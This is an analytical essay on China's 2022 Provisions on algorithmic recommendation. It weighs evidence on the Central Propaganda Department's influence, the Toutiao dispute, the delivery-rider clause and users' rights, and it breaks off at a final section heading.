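# The Central Propaganda Department's Priorities in China's 2022 Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions

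## The Provisions and the Propaganda Department's part in them

A recommendation algorithm is software that chooses which items a user of an online service sees, and in what order. It uses records of what the user has watched, clicked on or searched for to estimate what they are likely to want next. The short-video app Douyin, TikTok's counterpart in mainland China, feeds clips to more than 600 million daily users according to their preferences and data (Qu, *China's top propaganda agencies want to limit the role of algorithms*). The feed of the social network Weibo is another example (The Diplomat, *Understanding China's Draft Algorithm Regulations*, 2021).

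China's rules for such software are the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services, 35 articles that took effect on 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, drafted them. Their scope is wider than the title suggests. Article 2, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), the work of a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, covers five types of algorithm:

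- generative or synthetic algorithms, which produce text, images, sound or video;
- personalized recommendation algorithms, which pick items for one user on the strength of that user's record;
- ranking and selection algorithms, which put items in order, as in a list of trending topics;
- search filter algorithms, which settle what a query returns;
- dispatching and decision-making algorithms, which hand out work, such as orders to delivery riders.

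The list ends with "and other such algorithmic technologies", so it is not exhaustive.

Article 6 is the part of the Provisions closest to propaganda work. It requires providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy", and Article 11 applies the first of these duties to front pages, trending lists and other prominent places. Both phrases are Communist Party vocabulary. "Positive energy" means uplifting content that supports the Party's aims. "Mainstream", as Hong Kong Free Press explains, refers in Chinese political language to the Party's own priorities rather than prevailing opinion. Much of the remaining text covers other matters, including minors, delivery workers' pay, price discrimination, and a duty on some services to file their algorithms with the CAC.

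The CAC published a draft in its own name on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). The CAC approved the final text at a meeting on 16 November. The Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the State Administration for Market Regulation also agreed to it. The heads of all four bodies signed the decree on 31 December 2021.

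The Central Propaganda Department, the Party body that directs propaganda and ideological work, did not sign the Provisions. Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* gives its official English name as the Publicity Department. Its head is Li Shulei, a member of the Politburo, whom Xinhua's *2026 China Internet Civilization Conference held in Nanning* (2026) identified in that post in May. The Provisions give the Department no role by name. Article 3 assigns supervision to the CAC and to departments of the State Council, China's cabinet, and Article 34 leaves interpretation to the four signatories.

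The Propaganda Department could have influenced the Provisions without signing them. The Provisions have the form of a departmental rule, a class of legislation that State Council agencies issue, as DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) explains. A Party department would not ordinarily sign such a rule even if it had contributed to it, so evidence of any influence would have to come from elsewhere.

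### The documents the Department did sign

The strongest evidence is a policy document published on 17 September 2021, three weeks after the CAC's draft, while the comment period was still open. Nine bodies issued these Guiding Opinions on algorithm governance, and the Department is listed second, after the CAC. The full text, in DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), sets a goal of building a governance system for algorithms over about three years and calls for faster drafting of algorithm rules like the Provisions.

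Two of its fifteen points bear directly on the Department's work. In point 12, the nine bodies ask for "correct political direction, public opinion orientation, and value orientation" in the use of algorithms, and want companies to use them to spread positive energy. In point 15, they warn that the abuse of algorithms creates hidden risks in ideology, economic development, and social management. Point 8, on security assessments, also lists ideology first among the risks that assessors are to study.

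The Department committed its own hierarchy to the policy as well as putting its name to it. The cover notice went to provincial Party propaganda departments alongside the provincial offices of the CAC and the ministries, and point 3 includes propaganda departments among the bodies that are to supervise algorithms jointly.

It is unclear how much of the policy was the Department's idea. All nine bodies signed all fifteen points, and much of the text deals with transparency, complaints, intellectual property and technical innovation. The Department is a plausible source for points 12 and 15, which fall within its remit, but the CAC is also responsible for online content and could have written both. Unlike the Provisions, the Guiding Opinions set policy for officials to carry out and contain no penalties for companies.

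An earlier document is narrower, but the CAC was not involved in it. In early August 2021, the Department issued guidelines on criticism of literature, film and the other arts with the culture ministry, the broadcasting regulator and two official associations of artists and writers. According to Caixin's *Algorithms in the Crosshairs as Authorities Issue New Commentary Guidelines* (2021), the issuers wanted "comprehensive governance" of algorithmic recommendation in order to "prevent the dissemination of erroneous content". Qu took this as an attempt to limit the role of algorithms in distributing content. The motive, Qu suggested, was that the most popular items on Weibo were often film stars' private lives and scandals, while the reviews that the authorities wanted people to read could easily lose relevance.

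The guidelines show that the Department wanted tighter control of recommendation algorithms more than three weeks before the CAC published its draft, but they don't show that it designed the controls. They mainly covered how critics should write, and Caixin found it unclear what they would change in the underlying operations of companies such as Weibo and ByteDance, which owns Douyin.

### Zhuang Rongwen's two posts

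Zhuang Rongwen signed the Provisions as director of the CAC while also serving as a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department. The US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/ Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021) lists him in both posts as of April 2021, four months before the draft. He has held both posts since 2018. On 1 December 2026, the CAC reposted his essay on governing the "online ecosystem", *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (Zhuang, 2026), from the Party journal *Qiushi*. The essay lists him as deputy head of the Department, director of the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and director of the CAC. The Office and the CAC are the Party and state names of a single institution.

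The overlap predates Zhuang's tenure. The CAC began in 2011 as an office inside the State Council Information Office, which was the government name of the Party's External Propaganda Office. Its first director was also a vice director of the Central Propaganda Department. DigiChina describes the CAC as still intertwined with the propaganda system, and since 2018 it has stood directly under the Party's Central Committee. It is therefore somewhat misleading to treat the CAC, which drafted the Provisions, as a state regulator separate from the Party's propaganda system.

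The double post means, at a minimum, that someone in the Department's leadership knew the Provisions well, since he signed them. It also gave the Department an obvious way to make its wishes known to the CAC, but the CAC could have used it just as easily to tell the Department its plans. The CAC also did not need outside drafters, since the US-China Business Council lists among the CAC's divisions a Bureau of Policies and Regulations whose job is to draft internet policies and regulations.

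Zhuang's 2026 essay suggests that he sees regulation and propaganda as parts of the same job. He counts the Provisions, along with the rules on synthetic media, among China's achievements in governing the internet by law. In a passage on strengthening mainstream opinion online, he also includes recommendation algorithms among the newer channels that require the Party to communicate more effectively.

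### Where the wording came from

Zhuang had written about both algorithms and positive energy three years before the draft, in an essay published in *Qiushi* in September 2018, soon after he took over the CAC. DigiChina's *China’s New Top Internet Official Lays Out Agenda for Party Control Online* (2018) translates the essay in full. Zhuang wrote that "positive energy is the overall requirement" for online propaganda, and he named firm control as the second principle. He also called for "key management technologies" for individualized recommendation algorithms, short videos and streaming, to eliminate illegal information.

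The slogan came from Xi Jinping, who gave its full form on 25 January 2019 at a Politburo study session on media convergence, the merging of newspapers and broadcasters with online media. The full Chinese text of the speech is in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *支书参阅* (2019), a reading sheet for student Party branches, and CCAS's *Xi Jinping on Media* records that *Qiushi* published it on 15 March. Xi said he had often described positive energy as the overall requirement and keeping control as the hard principle, and he now added that using it well is the real skill. The nine bodies copied all three parts into the opening section of the Guiding Opinions.

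The speech also contains the closest known forerunner of Article 6. Xi asked for experiments with artificial intelligence in gathering, producing, distributing and receiving news, and in the same sentence told his audience to steer "algorithms" with mainstream value orientation (用主流价值导向驾驭"算法") to improve the guidance of public opinion. That sentence is about news media and does not call for a regulation, but Xi also discussed commercial platforms. He wanted the Party to manage them well and use them well, and he said that no medium, online or offline, may be a place outside the law or an enclave of public opinion. Wan's *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径*, a Chinese academic article about the phrase, interprets it as a claim to three kinds of power, over leadership, management and discourse.

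Set side by side, the documents share less than their common tone suggests.

| Phrase | Zhuang's essay, 2018 | Xi's speech, 2019 | CAC draft, August 2021 | Guiding Opinions, September 2021 | Final Provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive energy" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Positive energy as "the overall requirement" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Correct political direction, opinion orientation and value orientation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
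| "Mainstream value orientation" | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Upward and toward the good | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The phrase that makes Article 6 political, "mainstream value orientation", appears in Xi's speech and in both versions of the Provisions, but not in the Guiding Opinions, the one document on algorithm governance in general that the Department signed. "Positive energy" is too common a phrase to show who wrote the article. By 2021 an official in almost any part of the system could have written Article 6 from published speeches. The wording is good evidence that the Provisions put Party policy into legal form, but it reveals little about which Party body did this.

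### The draft of August 2021

The draft of 27 August already contained the opening paragraph of Article 6, including both slogans, word for word as in the final text, and its Article 11 already required mainstream content in prominent places. The Guiding Opinions came out three weeks later, so the CAC cannot have taken these clauses from the published version, though it may have seen an earlier one. Nine bodies rarely agree on a text in three weeks, so the CAC, which heads the list of issuers, was probably working on both documents that summer.

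If the Department pressed for stronger language during the autumn, the differences between the draft and the final text should show some trace of it, and a few changes might reflect this. In Article 1, which lists the purposes of the Provisions, "carry forward the Socialist core value view" moved from the end of the list to near the front, ahead of national security. A new Article 13 requires a licence for online news services, bans algorithmically generated fake news, and forbids providers to spread news from outlets outside the range set by the state. This addition is the closest to the Department's concerns, but DigiChina points out that the fake-news ban parallels a 2019 rule on audiovisual services, so the CAC already had a model for it.

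Other changes are harder to attribute to the Propaganda Department. The final text requires companies to run technology ethics reviews, which the Guiding Opinions had also asked for and which have little to do with propaganda. A ban on using algorithms for monopolistic conduct probably came from the market regulator. The draft also set a fine of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan for companies that violated Article 11, the duty to display mainstream content, if they refused to correct the violation or the case was serious. The final text removes that fine and leaves penalties to other laws and rules. Those penalties may be harsher, but this is not obviously a change a propaganda department would have asked for.

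No public record shows the Department drafting or editing any part of the Provisions, but any comments it exchanged with the CAC in 2021 would most likely not have been made public. The CAC does not publish its internal structure or the annual disclosure report required of administrative agencies, and it sometimes releases summaries instead of full documents. DigiChina reports that China's Supreme People's Court held in 2018 that information from Party organizations is generally a Party matter and not subject to the disclosure rules.

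## The case that the Provisions are a tool of information control

On this reading, the CAC wrote the Provisions mainly to restore the Party's influence over which stories people see. The best evidence is the history of the rules, which Sheehan (2024) reconstructs in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* by following the term "algorithmic recommendation" through Chinese state media. Until late 2016, the term appeared every couple of months, usually in passing, in articles on business and technology. The articles then became more frequent and more critical, and several attacked the news app Jinri Toutiao. Sheehan concludes that the content rules reflect the original motive for the Provisions, and that the rules on users' rights and business practices were probably added later.

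### The dispute over Toutiao

ByteDance launched Toutiao ("Headlines") in 2012, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. Its software put together a separate news feed for each reader. In December 2016, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was a neutral platform whose algorithm only matched people with things that interested them, vulgar or not. He said that he did not want to teach users any values, that Toutiao was not a media company, and that it did not need an editor-in-chief.

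The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, answered on 23 December in an editorial that did not name Toutiao but argued that an era dominated by algorithms has "an even greater need" for editors-in-chief. In July 2017 the paper ran a commentary titled "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms" (translated by China Media Project, 2017), and in September its website published three more articles on consecutive days. The September articles objected that algorithms had replaced editors in choosing what to feature and trapped readers in an "information cocoon" without other viewpoints, and that Toutiao had copyright problems and could harm creators.

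Toutiao also drew complaints that had little to do with politics, because it carried misleading medical advertisements and borderline pornographic material. An employee of another algorithm-driven app told Sheehan that its team added sexual content to people's feeds whenever monthly user numbers dipped.

Sheehan nevertheless thinks the main cause was the Party's loss of control over which stories reached the public. Since 1949, the Party had largely decided which news the media featured. Commercial media and websites weakened that power, but a person still chose each prominent story, and officials could hold that person responsible. On Toutiao, software selected different stories for different readers. Officials could still punish the company, but they had no editor to blame for a particular story and no single front page to inspect.

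Readers could also use the software to avoid official news. Laskai, in *Arguing with Robots*, quotes a Chinese friend who thought Toutiao's biggest appeal was that it filtered out state media. One friend's remark is weak evidence, but ByteDance's own tests give it some support. According to Meng and Dai, Zhang told investors in 2017 that viewership "drops off precipitously" when the app serves alternatives such as international affairs, science and technology. He did not mention official news, but a feed based on clicks probably would not have shown it more often.

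ByteDance tried to placate the authorities. In September 2017, Laskai writes, its executives showed officials from the CAC, the broadcasting regulator and the Central Propaganda Department a new database for detecting rumours. The Department therefore had some contact with the company about its technology about four years before the CAC published its draft, although Laskai does not report what the officials asked for.

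In December, the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers for spreading vulgar content and running a news platform without a permit. Two days later, the company closed its social news channel and set users' default channel to "New Era," which promoted the Party's account of events. In April 2018, app stores had to stop offering Toutiao for three weeks. Sheehan attributes this order to the CAC, while TechNode (2018) attributes it to the broadcasting regulator, which also permanently closed ByteDance's joke app. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that three other apps disappeared from the stores at the same time.

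Zhang's public apology on 11 April reversed most of what he had told *Caijing*. In China Media Project's translation, he wrote that technology "must be led by the socialist core value system" and should broadcast positive energy. He promised to distribute "authoritative media", meaning Party-controlled outlets, more widely, to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000, and to strengthen the company's editor-in-chief system. The letter already contained much of what Articles 6 and 11 now require of every platform.

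### The 2019 rules

A download ban punishes a company but doesn't specify how its software should work. The CAC first issued binding rules on that in the Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, which Zhuang signed in December 2019 and which took effect in March 2020.

These rules sort content into three classes, and Hao translates the full lists in *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*. The approved list begins with material that promotes Xi Jinping Thought and the Party's policies, and also includes economic achievements, socialist core values and content in good taste. Illegal content ranges from subversion of state power to obscenity and rumours that disturb social order. The third class, harmful content, includes exaggerated headlines, celebrity scandal, sexual innuendo, gore and vulgarity.

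Article 11 of the 2019 rules encouraged platforms to uphold mainstream value orientation and to display approved content in prominent places. These included news front pages, trending lists, the recommendation panels of online shops, and even the decorative skins of keyboard apps. Platforms could not show harmful content in any of them. Article 12 required platforms with personalized recommendations to build models that met these standards and to set up a mechanism for manual intervention.

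Sheehan calls the 2019 rules a "relatively crude preview" of the later ones and says they already made the display of approved content compulsory. However, the Chinese text of Article 11 of the 2019 rules only "encourages" (鼓励) it. Article 12 made this less clear by requiring recommendation models to comply with Article 11, even though part of that article was optional. The equivalent article in the 2022 Provisions uses "shall" (应当), which made displaying approved content on front pages and trending lists a duty.

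The subject had also moved up the Party hierarchy by December 2020, when the Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms among the internet matters that needed legislation. The CAC published its draft eight months later. In its official explanation of the Provisions, quoted in a translation published by the US think tank CSIS, the CAC warns that the misuse of algorithms threatens "ideological security", as well as social fairness and users' rights.

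### What Articles 6 and 9 to 14 make a platform do

Article 11 puts the general aim of Article 6 into practice by requiring platforms to display mainstream content prominently and give their staff a way to override the software. Neither article defines "mainstream values". The class of approved content in the 2019 rules is probably the best guide, because the CAC used the same phrase there for many of the same places on a platform.

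Article 9 requires platforms to keep a database of features for recognizing illegal and harmful content. When they find illegal content, they must stop its transmission at once, delete it, keep a record and report it to the authorities. They must handle harmful content under the existing rules on the content ecosystem. If synthetic content has no label, they must add one before letting it circulate further.

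Article 10 covers the profiles that platforms keep of their users. A profile might include tags such as "football" or "used cars", which the software uses to choose items. Platforms may not add keywords from illegal or harmful content to these profiles as interests or tags and base recommendations on them. This goes further than deleting a single post, because without the keyword the software has less information for finding similar posts to show the same person.

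This has a technical limit. In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out that explicit tags are only a small part of how Douyin chooses videos. The app also uses signals such as which videos a person watches and for how long. Such a system could learn that someone likes a banned subject without storing a word for it.

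Article 12 is the weakest evidence for the control reading, although the English translation can make it look stronger. DigiChina translates one of the article's methods as "content de-weighting", which suggests pushing unwelcome items down the ranking. The Chinese term, 内容去重, means removing duplicate content, because 重 can mean "weight" but here means "repeat". The other method, "scattering", spreads similar items apart. Both methods make a feed more varied, and Article 12 encourages but does not require them.

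Article 13 restricts the supply of news through its licence requirement and its limit on outlets. Platforms also have little ability to produce their own news. For a study published by Columbia Journalism Review, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center interviewed 26 people from 19 organizations, mainly in the Chinese news business, in 2019 and 2020. They found that regulators deny internet companies the right to conduct interviews, so the companies rely on publishers for political and social news. An algorithm can comply with Article 13 and rank news in any order, but it can only draw on a pool that the state has already narrowed.

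Article 14 forbids platforms to use algorithms for fake accounts, fake likes and the manipulation of rankings.

### A trending list of ten items

An invented example shows how these duties combine. Suppose a platform's software ranks ten items by the number of clicks in the past hour.

| Rank by clicks | Item | What the platform does | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gossip about a film star's affair | Takes it off the list | 2019 rules, Articles 7 and 11 |
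| 2 | A copy of the same gossip | Removes the duplicate | Article 12 (optional) |
| 3 | A false rumour that a bank is failing | Deletes, records and reports it | Article 9 |
| 4 | An unlabelled AI-generated video of a storm | Adds a label | Article 9 |
| 5 | A blogger's own news report on a chemical leak | Removes it as news from an unapproved source | Article 13 |
| 6 | A song that the platform boosted with fake likes | Stops the boosting, and the song drops out | Article 14 |
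| 7 | A football result | Leaves it alone | None |
| 8 | A new phone | Leaves it alone | None |
| 9 | A noodle recipe | Leaves it alone | None |
| 10 | A state news agency's report on a new railway | Moves it up | Article 11 |

Five of the ten items remain, so the platform has five places to fill. Article 11 requires it to present approved content but does not specify how much. The railway story at the top might be enough, or officials might expect several more like it. Article 10 also prohibits the platform from recording the bank rumour's keywords as an interest of the people who clicked on it, which affects their personal feeds.

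The example includes more items affected by the duties than a real trending list would. Most trending items are probably like the football result, and clicks can still determine their order. The duties affect which items are barred and which are promoted, but they leave much ordinary entertainment untouched.

### The tension between Articles 11 and 14

Moving the railway story from tenth place to first changes a ranking to influence what people read. Article 11 requires this kind of intervention, but Article 14 appears to forbid it. Article 14 bars platforms from using algorithms to block information, recommend items excessively, manipulate ranked lists or search results, or control hot searches, if doing so influences online public opinion or evades supervision. Both articles use the same Chinese word for intervention, 干预.

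An employee who moves a story up a list can have the same effect on readers as code that does so. It is therefore not very convincing to reconcile Articles 11 and 14 by saying that Article 11 covers intervention by hand and Article 14 covers intervention by algorithm.

The CAC more plausibly wrote Article 14 with commercial abuse in mind. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, gave examples in an interview for *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms* (Schoenmakers, 2021). Companies can use fake accounts to vote for contestants in television talent shows or to raise a restaurant's position on a review site. Banning such tricks protects consumers and competitors, and would make sense even in a country without a propaganda system.

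Commercial abuse does not explain all of Article 14, however. Article 22 of the 2019 rules also banned interfering with the presentation of information, but only where the interference infringed other people's rights or served illegal gain. The 2022 version refers instead to influencing public opinion and evading supervision. Together with Article 11, it lets a platform tilt a trending list towards official priorities but makes it risky to tilt the list in any other direction that might affect opinion. The two articles are consistent if the aim is to keep the Party in control of the public agenda. However, no article states an exception for official priorities, so platforms have to infer it.

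### From removing content to ordering it

Creemers gives the clearest account of why the Party would want such rules. When the draft came out, he observed in DigiChina's collection that China was already known to control content through censorship, which removes information, and propaganda, which supplies official content, and that the draft also addressed how content is presented and prioritized. He explains this by the abundance of information. When people have only a few newspapers and channels, the authorities can control most of what they read by deciding what goes into them. The order of items matters much more when there are millions of posts to choose from, because a post that no feed recommends is almost as hard to find as one that a censor has deleted.

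Creemers told Schoenmakers that the rules on recommended content are partly about "opening up space for propaganda authorities" to ensure that politically desirable material reaches people. Creemers was interpreting the draft as an outside expert and did not cite internal documents, but his interpretation closely fits the text of Article 11.

This kind of control predates the Provisions. The 2019 rules already dealt with prominent display, and officials also had informal methods. Creemers described constant communication, often by phone, in which propaganda authorities tell media organizations which content to prioritize. The Tow Center's researchers found that all news apps and websites pinned a daily set of politically important articles at the top.

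For this reason, Creemers doubted that the Provisions would make state intervention much easier. He thought they mainly supplied a legal basis and "a clear and non-negotiable process" for intervention that already happened. This may understate the change. Officials can phone a platform to have one article put at the top of every screen, but they can't easily arrange the many items below it this way, because those differ from user to user. The Tow Center's interviewees did not think the pinned articles were enough to offset personalization. A team leader at one news aggregator recalled finding that its algorithm had pushed only vulgar content, without "a single serious piece of news". The Provisions can influence this part of the feed because they place standing duties on platforms over user profiles and recommendation models.

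Creemers also warned that political content is not the only issue, and connected the rules to the Party's paternalistic attitude to morality online. The 2019 list of harmful content supports this view, since most of it concerns taste and decency. Control over the order of content can serve both political and moral purposes. In the example, the film star's affair would come off the list even if no one wanted the space for a story about a railway.

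### Whether Article 6 is only aspirational

The case that the Provisions are a tool of information control would be weaker if their political language had no practical effect. Nobody can measure whether a platform has spread enough "positive energy", and Party leaders often use the phrase to exhort. At a Politburo study session that the *People's Daily* reported in November 2025, Xi called for stronger guidance of platforms so that they would consciously spread positive energy, which is closer to encouragement than to a legal standard.

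But *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) distinguishes the slogans in Article 6 from "more concrete measures" elsewhere in the Provisions, such as the duty to intervene manually in lists of hot topics. An inspector could check compliance with Article 10 by searching a platform's user tags for banned keywords, and with Article 11 by opening the app, looking at the front page and the hot searches, and asking which employees can change them. The opening sentence of Article 6 contains nothing comparable to check.

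Article 10 is the firmer of the two concrete duties because it is a plain prohibition and the Provisions themselves set a fine for breaking it. Article 11 is partly vague, since a platform can't know how much approved content is enough, but it names the parts of the screen it covers and a mechanism the platform must build.

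## The case that they are broad regulation of internet platforms

Articles 6 to 22 of the Provisions set out platforms' main duties, and fewer than half of these articles concern content. Nine of the seventeen, Article 8 and Articles 15 to 22, deal with addiction, competition, transparency, minors, older people, working conditions, prices and complaints. On the reading that the Provisions are broad platform regulation, these duties are central, and the CAC wrote them as part of a wider effort to rein in large internet companies.

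### The backlash against large platforms

Paul Triolo, then a senior fellow at the Paulson Institute, a US think tank, made this case in DigiChina's collection of expert comments on the draft. He wrote that officials had not considered recommendation algorithms when they planned China's main internet laws in 2016. Alibaba and Tencent then spread, largely unregulated, into many parts of the economy, and their predatory practices helped cause a backlash. Xi also began to signal that private technology companies had to benefit society as well as make profits. Triolo took the draft as a warning that regulators would look into any online business practice that was unpopular, exploited user data or could have bad social effects.

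Triolo also applied this reading to Articles 6 and 11. In his view, the duties on "mainstream value orientations" and "positive energy", like the bans on addictive algorithms, were attempts to stop algorithms from harming users. This fits poorly with the 2019 rules, whose list of approved content begins with Xi Jinping Thought. His account works better for the rest of the 2022 provisions.

Chinese legal commentators put more weight on the technology. Two days after the Provisions took effect, the CAC published one such commentary, translated in CSIS's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*. It presents the Provisions as a response to worldwide concern about "black boxes" (systems whose workings outsiders cannot inspect), discrimination and information cocoons. It also praises the separate rules for minors, older people, workers and consumers. Because the CAC published it, the commentary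 is better evidence of how the CAC wanted the Provisions to look than of why it wrote them.

A second legal commentary, also translated by CSIS, divides the harms into labelling, manipulation and discrimination. It discusses information cocoons and the exploitation of delivery riders together under manipulation. It also cites the Central Propaganda Department's guidelines on arts criticism and explains that the Provisions went further by making binding rules against manipulation. The commentator evidently saw no conflict between protecting users and guiding what they read.

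A person in an information cocoon might miss official news as well as opposing views, so a rule against cocoons fits either reading of the provisions. Regulators have continued to group these problems together. According to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024), a campaign by the four agencies that issued the provisions covered cocoons, manipulated trending topics, riders' rights and price discrimination.

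### What Article 8 and Articles 15 to 22 require

Article 8 requires platforms to check their models, data and results regularly, and bans models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The draft had referred to "high-value" spending. The final wording could also cover someone who buys cheap virtual gifts every night.

Articles 16, 17 and 22 protect users in general. Platforms must tell people that they use recommendation algorithms and publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. They must offer either a version that ignores personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off, and let users choose or delete the tags that describe them. If an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights, the platform must provide an explanation and bear liability under the law. Platforms must also provide an accessible channel for complaints,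 with a stated procedure and time limits.

The next four articles protect particular groups:

- **Minors (Article 18):** platforms may not push material that could lead them to copy dangerous acts or violate social morals, or use algorithms to get them addicted.
- **Older people (Article 19):** services must take account of their needs in areas such as travel and medical care, and platforms must watch for fraud.
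- **Dispatched workers (Article 20):** platforms must protect their pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay, hours and rewards.
- **Consumers (Article 21):** platforms may not use a person's preferences or buying habits to set unreasonably different prices or terms.

Article 21 addresses a practice that Chinese consumers call "big data swindling", in which a loyal customer pays more than a new one for the same thing. CSIS's second commentary cites a November 2020 survey in which 73% of respondents opposed it. The Provisions do not define "unreasonable", so it is unclear whether Article 21 would cover an ordinary discount for new customers.

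Several of these duties already existed in other Chinese rules. The culture and tourism ministry had banned such pricing by online travel companies in 2020. ChinaTalk's *Is China showing us the way in regulating algorithms?* quotes Creemers as saying that a 2019 consumer protection law already required an off switch for automated services. This overlap supports Triolo's view because it shows the CAC extending existing consumer regulation to algorithms.

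### How delivery riders entered the rules

In September 2020, the magazine *Renwu* ("People") published a long investigation of food delivery, translated by Chuang as *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020). Software at the two dominant companies, Meituan and Ele.me, assigned orders and set the riders' deadlines, which kept getting shorter. A former Meituan station manager recalled that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Late riders risked bad reviews, pay cuts and dismissal, so many ran red lights or rode against the traffic. One rider in Shanghai estimated that obeying the traffic laws would halve the number of orders he could deliver.

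The article caused an outcry. Meituan promised the next day to give riders eight minutes of flexible time, while Ele.me let customers offer to wait longer, which critics said merely passed the responsibility to them. In a November post, the CAC urged companies not to make consumers "prisoners to algorithms". The following July, the market regulator and the CAC led seven agencies in telling delivery platforms to use a "moderate algorithm" rather than "the strictest algorithm" when setting deadlines. The CAC released its draft a month later, with a clause on dispatched workers.

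Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry had led to the clause. Sheehan does not name the advisers, but their account is more direct evidence than exists for the origin of most of the Provisions. It shows that people outside the propaganda system could influence the text. Sociologists had studied the riders for years, journalists used their research, and the public reaction persuaded regulators to act.

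The propaganda system still had some reach over these people. *Renwu* belongs to a state-owned publisher, and an interview it ran with a Wuhan doctor in March 2020 disappeared within hours. But the article on riders spread widely, and state media joined in the criticism. Sheehan also argues that the CAC is sensitive to public anger because it monitors and censors online discussion. The system that controls information may therefore have helped the riders' complaints reach the people writing the rules.

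The clause, or the pressure behind it, had some effect on companies. An engineering manager at one delivery platform told Sheehan in 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. It is less clear whether riders' lives improved, and Sheehan cites anecdotal evidence that their work remained gruelling and precarious.

### The market regulator's clause

The competition clause came from inside the government. The August draft, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), already prohibited improper competition and "self-preferencing", in which a platform favours its own products over its rivals'. The final text gained a separate Article 15 when the State Administration for Market Regulation became a signatory. That article also bans monopolistic conduct, unreasonable restrictions on other providers and obstruction of their services.

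Sheehan thinks the market regulator most likely asked for this, since it was acting against platform monopolies at the time. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the regulator's draft guidelines of August 2021 opposed using algorithms to block links to rival platforms. The new article is broader than the old wording but no longer mentions self-preferencing by name.

The changes to the Provisions between the draft and the final text show the market regulator's influence more clearly than the Central Propaganda Department's. This does not show that the regulator had more influence overall, because the Department could have made its views known before the draft was published in August.

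### What changed for users

Other late changes affected users directly, some for the better and some for the worse.

| Subject | Draft, August 2021 | Final Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory or biased user tags | Ban | No ban |
| Control over user tags | Choose, revise or delete | Choose or delete |
| Algorithms with a major effect on users' rights | Users may demand an explanation and a remedy | Platforms must explain and bear liability under the law |
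| Removing duplicates and spreading out similar items | Compulsory | Optional |
| Penalty for having no off switch | Left to other laws | Fine of up to 100,000 yuan |
| Older people | No article | Article 19 |
| Dispatched workers | General duty to protect their rights | Names pay, rest and holidays |

The removal of the ban on discriminatory tags weakens the case that the provisions are broad platform regulation. CSIS's second commentary defends the change, arguing that "discriminatory" and "biased" were too broad and vague to enforce. But the CAC kept "mainstream value orientations", which is no clearer. Article 21 still covers unfair prices and terms, but it would probably not stop a platform from using a biased tag to decide who sees a job advertisement.

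The change to Article 12 also weakens the reading, since spreading out similar items is one of the few direct remedies for an information cocoon. But the rule requiring an off switch became easier to enforce. Where no other law provides a penalty, the Provisions now set a fine for breaking Articles 8, 16, 17 and 22 if a company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. They leave penalties for breaking Articles 15 and 18 to 21 to other laws.

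### Whether the rights can work

Helen Toner doubted that some of these rights would mean much on an app like Douyin, which is designed to keep people watching. She was unsure how such an app could comply with a ban on addictive design. Deleting tags would change little, since they are only a small part of what Douyin uses to choose videos. Showing users their full viewing records would not help much either. TikTok already lets people download their data, but what they get is thousands of rows of video IDs and viewing times.

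Explaining recommendations is similarly difficult, because even engineers often cannot say why a complex model chose a particular video. Toner concluded that users' only real option on Douyin would probably be to turn off personalization, and she found it hard to imagine many doing so.

Claudia Vernotti reported for TechNode that WeChat, Douyin, Weibo and Taobao had all added a switch to turn off personalization by mid-March 2022. Xiong Jie, an IT professional, tested the switches on Taobao and the question-and-answer site Zhihu for the article translated in CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. Xiong had trouble finding the settings in several major apps. With personalization off, Zhihu's "Select" page showed no more than three new items a day, kept repeating old answers and never included anything from the site's own list of popular topics. Xiong suspected that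 Zhihu was making the feed worse to discourage people from using the switch. Article 17 sets no standard for the quality of the alternative.

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, thought the switch could be costly for platforms if many people used it. The TechNode article compares it with Apple's option to turn off tracking, which 84% of iPhone users chose. But Apple asked people directly, whereas Chinese apps put the choice in their settings. Chinese users may also be less determined than their complaints suggest. Xu and Cheng (2022) surveyed them about algorithms and found that their behaviour often did not match their concerns, which they weighed against convenience.

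Users who want to go further have trouble proving their case. The lawyer Liu Xinyu told Xinmin Weekly (2023) about a law student whose dance videos usually got a few hundred views. One suddenly got dozens of times as many, along with abusive comments calling it sexually suggestive. She suspected that the platform had tagged the video that way and pushed it to people who wanted such material, but the evidence was in the platform's systems. Even if she had found the tag, Article 17 would not have let her delete it, because it covers tags on users, not videos. In pricing disputes, Liu said, a company that expects to lose may offer the customer five or ten free plane tickets to settle and avoid a judgment against it.

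### Protection from companies but not from the state

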